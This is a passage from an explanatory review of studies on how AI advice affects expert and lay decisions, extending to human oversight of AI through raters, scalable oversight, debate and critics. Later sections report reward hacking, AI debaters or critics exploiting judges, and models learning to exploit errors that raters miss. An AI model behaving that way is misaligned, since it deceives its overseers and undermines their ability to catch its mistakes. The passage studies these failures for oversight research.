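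When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for the same kind of case without AI. When the recommendation was good, they did so in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% without AI. The increase with poor recommendations could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically clear. When the recommendation was poor, plans one step away were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

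Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that when physicians disagreed with a recommendation, it prompted them to reconsider the case and move part of the way towards it. A few comments support this. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, five had seen a single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision," which sounds more like an effect of accountability than of good advice.

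Physicians with recommendations still over-relied on them. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Adapting the advice offset only some of the harm.

The other two formats led to less useful changes. Physicians given options to consider chose one of the listed treatments more often than unaided physicians did (38.5% against 15.6%), whether the list was good or poor. Some disliked receiving very different suggestions with no basis for choosing between them. Listing options to avoid could also steer physicians away from good treatments. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, physicians chose the listed treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

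Partial acceptance helps only if the AI's mistakes are close to the right answer. In this trial they often were, but there were only six cases, so the result depends heavily on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. Partial acceptance also requires an answer that can be adjusted by degrees, such as a dose of fluid or the share of a debt that an auditor writes off. It isn't possible when the answer is yes or no, as when a radiologist decides whether to recall a woman.

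The trial has other limits. Most participants were academic specialists in lung medicine who were willing to join a study about AI, and the expert ratings are only a proxy for patient survival. Simpler cases might give a different result. Most importantly for designers of question-style aids, every format named treatments. The trial therefore did not test open questions such as "What would change your mind about giving more fluid?", which would have given physicians no list to follow, no warning to obey and nothing to adapt.

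### Pilots choosing where to land

An experiment with airline pilots supports less prescriptive help. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), 32 professional pilots tested four versions of software for choosing another airport. One version recommended airports in an emergency, one gave hints about possible problems throughout the flight, and a third did both. The fourth showed the same information about each airport without any AI.

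Each pilot flew three scenarios in a simulator with one of the versions. In the last scenario, the AI's assessment made Hanover look like the best choice but did not account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations than without AI. Pilots with hints, with or without recommendations, were more likely to consider factors beyond the AI's assessment and avoid Hanover, but they still chose it more often than pilots without AI.

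Recommendations did not save time compared with hints, because pilots had to stop and check the recommendations. Combining the two was faster in one scenario, where pilots had already used the hints to prepare a plan and the recommendation confirmed it. But when something interrupted them between normal flight and the emergency, they tended to go back to checking the AI's answer instead of working out their own.

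Only about eight of the 32 pilots used each of the four versions, so the experiment was too small to estimate the size of these effects well. The deciding scenario also tested only one kind of mistake. The AI had left out a fact that an attentive pilot could take into account, and a pilot who noticed it had to choose a different airport. The sepsis physicians faced poor estimates of which treatment worked best, and could often improve on them by changing one part of the plan. This difference may explain why a recommendation did more harm to the pilots' decisions than to the physicians'.

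The timing of the help also differed. Pilots saw the hints long before they had to decide, so they could work out the situation at a quiet moment. The physicians received their options along with the case and typically decided within two minutes. A list of options that arrives when people have to decide may give them more to read without helping them think. In two older experiments by Montazemi, informative guidance did better than suggestive guidance on complex tasks, so earlier research would not have predicted the sepsis result either.

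Pilots told Zhang that choosing an airport is easy once they have the facts, but collecting those facts from several places is hard. They praised even the version without AI because it put everything on one screen. When experts struggle mainly to gather information, an aid that asks them questions may add to the work they already find hardest.

### Delaying the recommendation

Designers can also keep the recommendation but delay it. Buçinca and colleagues compared showing the AI's suggestion immediately with their three cognitive forcing designs, in which people had to decide first, wait, or click before seeing it. The 199 lay participants had to pick which ingredient to remove from each meal and the best replacement for it. In a quarter of the meals, the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove.

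| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 48% of their choices, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. But people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly. If deciding before seeing the suggestion worked no better than the other designs, many people in that group probably found the right ingredient and then changed their answer.

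Total accuracy barely changed, although people did much better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. Rearranging the formula for aided accuracy gives a rough estimate, with the AI right in 75% of meals:

- **Suggestion shown immediately:** (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72
- **Cognitive forcing:** (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Cognitive forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. On these figures, it would lower total accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. This threshold is approximate because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted. It matters for expert review because a hospital would be unlikely to buy software that was wrong in a quarter of cases. With software above the threshold, the hospital would have to accept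 a few more errors overall in return for catching more of the software's mistakes.

People rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted an AI more or liked it better tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose an aid based on staff preference might therefore pick the one with which staff do worst when the AI is wrong.

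Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit of cognitive forcing varied with how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this measure and from 3% to 6% among people who scored low, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of finding the right ingredient, so the gap appeared only when they had to do more with their extra thinking time.

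Experts presumably also differ in how willing they are to think hard, and one expert's willingness may change between the start and the end of a shift. An aid that works only when the reviewer is willing to think hard would fail when the reviewer is most likely to miss something. Questions could have the same weakness, because they depend on the effort a person puts into answering.

The experiment shows what a pause can do, but it did not test whether asking a good question during the pause would help more.

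### Critiques of an expert's own work

Critiques have been tested with trained staff for longer than questions have. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which medical technologists identified antibodies in blood samples, a task that helps hospitals find safe blood for transfusion. Some used a program that criticised their work, while others had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with critiques made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group without support (p < 0.000005).

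This is encouraging because the participants were doing their own kind of work and the aid commented on their reasoning instead of replacing it. But the study only compared the aid with having no aid. A program that can criticise an analysis could often have supplied the answer, and technologists who received the answer might have made just as few mistakes, though they might have made more when the program was wrong. Guerlain and colleagues noted that few researchers had evaluated critiques.

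A much larger experiment tested critiques in everyday professional work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR, a leading AI conference that received 11,603 papers in 2025. Researchers in the field review the papers and help decide which ones to accept. When a reviewer submitted one of the randomly selected reviews, a language model checked each comment for several kinds of problem, and an hour later it posted feedback on any it had found. More than 20,000 reviews received feedback.

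Reviewers knew the feedback came from a language model. They could ignore it, and the software made no changes itself. They had committed to a judgment before they saw any feedback, so the model could not have anchored their first reading of the paper, but it could still have influenced how they revised their reviews.

The trial can show how critiques change what reviewers write, but it is less useful for measuring accuracy, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a paper deserves to appear at a conference, whereas a blood sample either contains an antibody or doesn't. A review can also become clearer and more specific while its verdict stays wrong. The trial is a better guide to method, because it shows that an organisation can randomise an aid across thousands of real cases while leaving the decision to the reviewer.

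### Comparing the studies

The table sets out what the studies measured when they scored people's answers. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | People | Aids compared | Accuracy | Accuracy when the aid was wrong | Time | Unaided skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | 204 lay people | Question, explained verdict, no help | Highest with questions, on flawed arguments | Not tested, AI always right | – | – |
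| Rani and colleagues | 67 lay people | Persuasive chatbot that sometimes asked questions | 21 points higher with the chatbot | Not tested, items the AI got wrong removed beforehand | 40-minute sessions | 15.3 points lower after a month |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 physicians | One recommendation, options to consider, options to avoid, no AI | 56.3%, 47.9%, 42.9%, 47.1% | At least 36% with one recommendation (calculated) | Median of 106 seconds per case, all formats together | Not measured |
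| Zhang | 32 pilots | Recommendations, hints, both, no AI | – | Best without AI, worst with recommendations alone | Recommendations no faster than hints | Not measured |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 lay people | Cognitive forcing, immediate suggestion, no AI | 57%, 56%, 42% (right ingredient) | 27%, 8%, 49% | – | Not measured |
| Guerlain and colleagues | Medical technologists | Critiques, no aid | Fewer misdiagnoses with critiques | – | – | – |

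The two studies that involved questions used lay people and an AI whose answers were right, while the studies that exposed people to wrong advice used other kinds of aid. So no study in the table shows that questions help experts when the AI behind them is wrong, and this is the evidence most needed to support the claim that questions preserve judgment.

The claim also has two parts: that reviewers with questions make better decisions on cases the AI gets wrong, and that they keep more of their own skill over the years. Questions could easily improve those decisions without preserving skill, for example if reviewers came to rely on them to know where to look. Rani's study is the only one in the table with a figure for unaided skill, and it did not assign people to receive questions.

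A single session may also make an aid look better or worse than it is. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people classified biographies by profession with an AI's recommendations. Their over-reliance rose over 50 tasks, whether they did the tasks all at once or in ten short sessions, so a brief trial may make recommendations look safer than they are. Questions might stay effective longer, since people can't simply agree with them, but they too could lose their effect with repetition.

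The sepsis trial should make designers cautious about treating all less prescriptive aids alike. Lists of options and warnings still showed physicians the AI's errors and gave them more to read. Hints helped pilots because they arrived early and described the airports, not because they were less definite than a recommendation. An open question differs from all of these aids and could produce better or worse results.

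None of these experiments tested lawyers, auditors or radiologists. Parkes studied insolvency decisions, which are close to auditing, but the participants were novices. Fregosi and Cabitza are comparing a conventional recommendation with contrasting explanations that support different answers. They expect their design to reduce over-reliance and help people keep their skills, but the experiment is still under way and the task is classifying content.

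Researchers could test the claim fairly by giving experts the same cases with a question, with a recommendation from the same AI model, or with no aid. The cases would need to include some that the model gets wrong, and the experts would need to return some months later for a test without help. Each group would have to make about 390 decisions on cases the model gets wrong for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on those cases. If each expert judged five such cases, each group would need nearly 80 experts, and more if some experts are consistently better than others. The sepsis trial recruited 247 physicians, so a study of this size is feasible.

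## What this means for people who check the work of AI systems

People also review the work of AI systems, judging whether a chatbot's answer is true or an AI agent's plan is safe, often with help from another AI. The experiments by Danry and Rani tested questions only with an AI that was right, but researchers who study this kind of review have also tested aids on cases where the AI is wrong. Their reviewers have mostly been lay people.

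### How people supervise AI systems

Companies that train language models need to know which outputs are good. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People may also check a model's work before the company releases the model and while customers are using it.

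People can check an AI system's work only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Anyone can see that a short poem doesn't rhyme, but it can take hours to find one false claim in a long research summary. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call it "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

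Showing raters an AI assistant's verdicts can make each rater more accurate and still let more errors through than if the raters and the assistant checked separately. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Unaided raters would catch 60 of them, the assistant would catch 80, and the company investigates any answer that either one flags. If the raters and the assistant make unrelated mistakes, both miss only about eight errors (100 × 0.4 × 0.2). If the raters see the assistant's verdicts and copy them, they catch 80 errors, but the other 20 get through because neither the raters nor the assistant flags them.

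### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested several kinds of help for raters on a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and built an AI system that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while raters working alone averaged 75.1%.

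The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the system's output. They focused on 280 sentences for which the system's confidence was 62% or lower. The system was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, and the table shows the raters' accuracy on them.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
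| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, a verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the verdict with its reasoning did best when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. For raters who saw only search results and quotations, accuracy rose eight points when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. They still had to decide what the evidence meant, much like the people in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments who read a nutrition fact and had to choose the meal themselves. The quotations may also have been accurate in many cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

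Less prescriptive help produced a better result here than in the sepsis experiment. A rater can check a quotation, whereas the list of treatments gave physicians more of the AI's opinions.

The benefit didn't last. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. An aid that helps new raters may therefore need to change as they improve.

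Evidence can help only if people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the system was, and could open two documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

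Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with a little over half of those who saw either kind of explanation. Explanations can therefore make people less likely to check, although in this experiment people accepted the AI's verdicts at similar rates with or without explanations, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Overall, they accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of incorrect ones.

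Warren and colleagues think that access to evidence may have prevented the over-reliance that explanations caused in earlier studies. But they had no group without evidence, so they couldn't test this. Rejecting a verdict also took no extra work, because people never had to do the further research. Screen layout probably matters too. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% clicked them.

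An AI system that supplies evidence can still mislead people by what it selects. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A system could exploit this by choosing documents full of numbers and leaving out a better one that disagrees.

### Splitting the work by the AI's confidence

A developer can let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send only the others to people. When Jain and colleagues did this with their 280 low-confidence sentences, using the majority verdict of several unaided raters, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters had search results and quotations to help them, it reached 91.3%. Both figures are higher than people or the AI achieved alone, a rare case of complementarity.

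Some of that gain may not carry over to new sentences, because the researchers picked the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Raters from earlier rounds could also take part in the round that produced the 91.3% figure, so practice may explain part of that rise.

This method also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 that people checked. Nobody checked the other 125, which make up about three-quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy.

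A developer could also have experts check a random tenth of the confident verdicts. Here that would mean about 164 sentences, containing 12 or 13 errors. Correcting those errors would barely change overall accuracy, but the developer would learn roughly how often the AI's confident verdicts are wrong and could study what the errors have in common.

### When reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to a wider range of tasks, including judging whether a model was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Rishub Jain, the first author of the Google DeepMind study, also led this project. The researchers chose tasks on which AI models still made many mistakes, and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items.

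The paper defines opportunity as the share of items where the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong, so using the human answer would correct an error. Risk is the share where the human answer is wrong and the AI's is right, so using the human answer would introduce an error. The table compares the most common answer among three unaided raters with the answer from Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The figures for items where both were right or both were wrong follow from the published percentages.

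| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to use the AI's answer or the raters' could raise accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, because only the raters were right on 12.7% of items. Choosing between the two answers could not correct the 22.0% of items that both got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items (the product of their error rates, 0.375 × 0.347), so people and the AI shared many errors before any assistance. Two AI models had even more errors in common, which is a reason to include people and not just add a second AI.

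Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into steps, filled in the steps where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Change when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
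|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Claude Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Steps partly filled in by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had its help. They correctly answered about 500 of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, and about 280 when they had its list of possible answers. The share of items that both the raters and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%.

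When Claude Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters rarely picked the right one. They did so 11% of the time in a set of tasks about lying models and 16% of the time in a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. Raters couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they may have found the same wrong answer convincing for the same reasons the model preferred it.

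Dividing the task into steps often left raters with little to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Raters were also worse at recognising unsafe plans when they had help. Without help, they correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one set, compared with 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the partly completed steps.

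Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that assistance caused the changes. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record that they assigned raters at random. The table also sorts items by whether each model was right when it worked alone, but raters may have seen different advice. On two sets of tasks, the models working alone could search the web but the assistants could not. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, although Jain and colleagues also found that raters did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

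Shi and colleagues tested splitting the work between humans and AI by confidence, using 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairs of human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Claude Sonnet's was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jain's method worked because the fact-checking system was much less accurate when its confidence was low. A developer would need to confirm that this is true for each new task before letting the AI decide any cases alone.

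### Questions for checking an answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a question-style aid with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which they knew were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

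Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, one question was about the exact meaning of the word that one option used for "cry". Participants with these questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers.

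The questions did not make people significantly more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong. When it was right, people who received questions moved less towards its answer. On this evidence, the questions increased under-reliance without reducing over-reliance, although the researchers had not planned either comparison in advance.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Suppose an answer makes five statements and its conclusion depends on the fifth, which is false. Someone who confirms the other four may become more confident in the conclusion without checking the fifth.

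The questions themselves may have been the problem. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. Among the first 67 participants, those with questions did significantly worse than those without. Among the remaining 39, who received a bonus for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to research, the difference was not significant.

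More importantly for designers, everyone saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment tested questions added to a recommendation, much like Fischer's back-pain prototype. It doesn't show what would happen if questions replaced the recommendation. Ten other people researched the task questions without AI help and averaged 73%. The group was too small to establish much, but their results give no sign that the AI's answers improved people's final judgments.

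Hiding the AI's answer may not remove the bias completely. Recchia and colleagues point out that reviewers may guess what a system would say. For example, someone asked whether a highly capable model is honest knows that the model would probably say yes, and may start out inclined to believe that answer.

### AI critics and debates

AI can also help reviewers by criticising another AI's output. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critique gives the reviewer a specific fault to check, but the reviewer can still miss whatever the critic missed.

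In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Proponents of debate hope that a true claim will be easier to defend than a false one when an opponent can expose its flaws. A debate is less prescriptive than a recommendation because the judge sees a case for each answer. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read AI arguments for both answers before questioning a chatbot were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

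In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. In another group, judges questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so its final lead was only about nine points.

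*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate led to more accurate judgments than a single AI advocate did, in this case of COVID-19 claims. People who already held mainstream scientific views benefited most. In Jain's fact-checking study, however, debate neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Debate gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest form of help, and many may have ignored it.

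Debaters can also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or anchoring. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

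Developers could replace the human judge with an AI, but AI judges have similar weaknesses. In Carro's tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' errors were mostly approvals of wrong answers, which made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 experimental combinations.

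Debate may be most useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more of the model's solutions while fewer of them were correct. In this failure, called reward hacking, the model learns to win approval without doing the task well. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

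The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even when the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful objection. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether a critic would protect people in the same way.

### How far the comparison with the professions holds

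Raters followed wrong AI verdicts much as physicians followed planted errors in diagnosis. But people who check AI systems work under different conditions from radiologists or auditors, and most of the differences make their job harder.

Many raters are not experts in what they judge. Jain and Shi recruited people online, and Jain's team did not select its participants for fact-checking skill. Experts might resist wrong answers better because they can draw on their own knowledge, but that advantage will shrink if models' answers come to reflect the same knowledge.

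Recchia and colleagues found a sign of this when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In the experiment, people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. The reanalysis showed that, on factual questions, chatbot users who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to be right. Chatbot users may have done well mainly by answering what they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to everything else, a strategy that fails once the chatbot knows everything they do.

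Raters also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. A biopsy can eventually tell a radiologist whether a shadow was cancer. For many tasks in AI oversight, such as judging an open-ended research report, nobody has an answer key. Kenton and colleagues note that if one existed, developers would train the model on it. Developers therefore have to measure how well people catch errors on tasks with known answers, and hope the result carries over to tasks without them.

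The system under review may also be much more accurate than the reviewer, in which case most of the reviewer's objections will be wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer correctly judges 80% of both its right and its wrong answers. The reviewer objects to 16 of the 20 wrong answers, but also to 196 of the right ones, so only about one objection in 13 is justified. If each objection overturned the AI's answer, the reviewer would do far more harm than good. If each led to a closer check instead, the reviewer could still help catch most of the errors, provided someone had a reliable way to do that check.

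The most important difference from mammography software is that a model may learn from its reviewers' approval. Mammography software doesn't normally change its marks to suit the radiologist who reads them, but human ratings directly shape many language models. Training then removes the mistakes raters notice, but it leaves or even rewards the ones they miss.

For example, a model might make 50 obvious errors, of which raters catch 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They miss 50 of the 100 errors. If training cuts the obvious errors to 10 but increases the subtle ones to 70, the model makes only 80 errors, but raters miss 58 of them. The approved answers then contain more mistakes even though the model is more accurate. Software that marks scans can also become harder to check as it improves, but that effect comes from the reader's attention, whereas here it comes from a larger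 share of errors that reviewers tend to miss.

Developers can give a random share of the outputs that AI-assisted raters review to raters who have no AI help. If the assisted raters increasingly approve answers that the unassisted raters reject, the model may be learning to exploit weaknesses that the raters share with their assistant. This comparison would miss errors that both groups accept, so developers also need to include answers they already know are wrong, especially ones that the assistant confidently approves.
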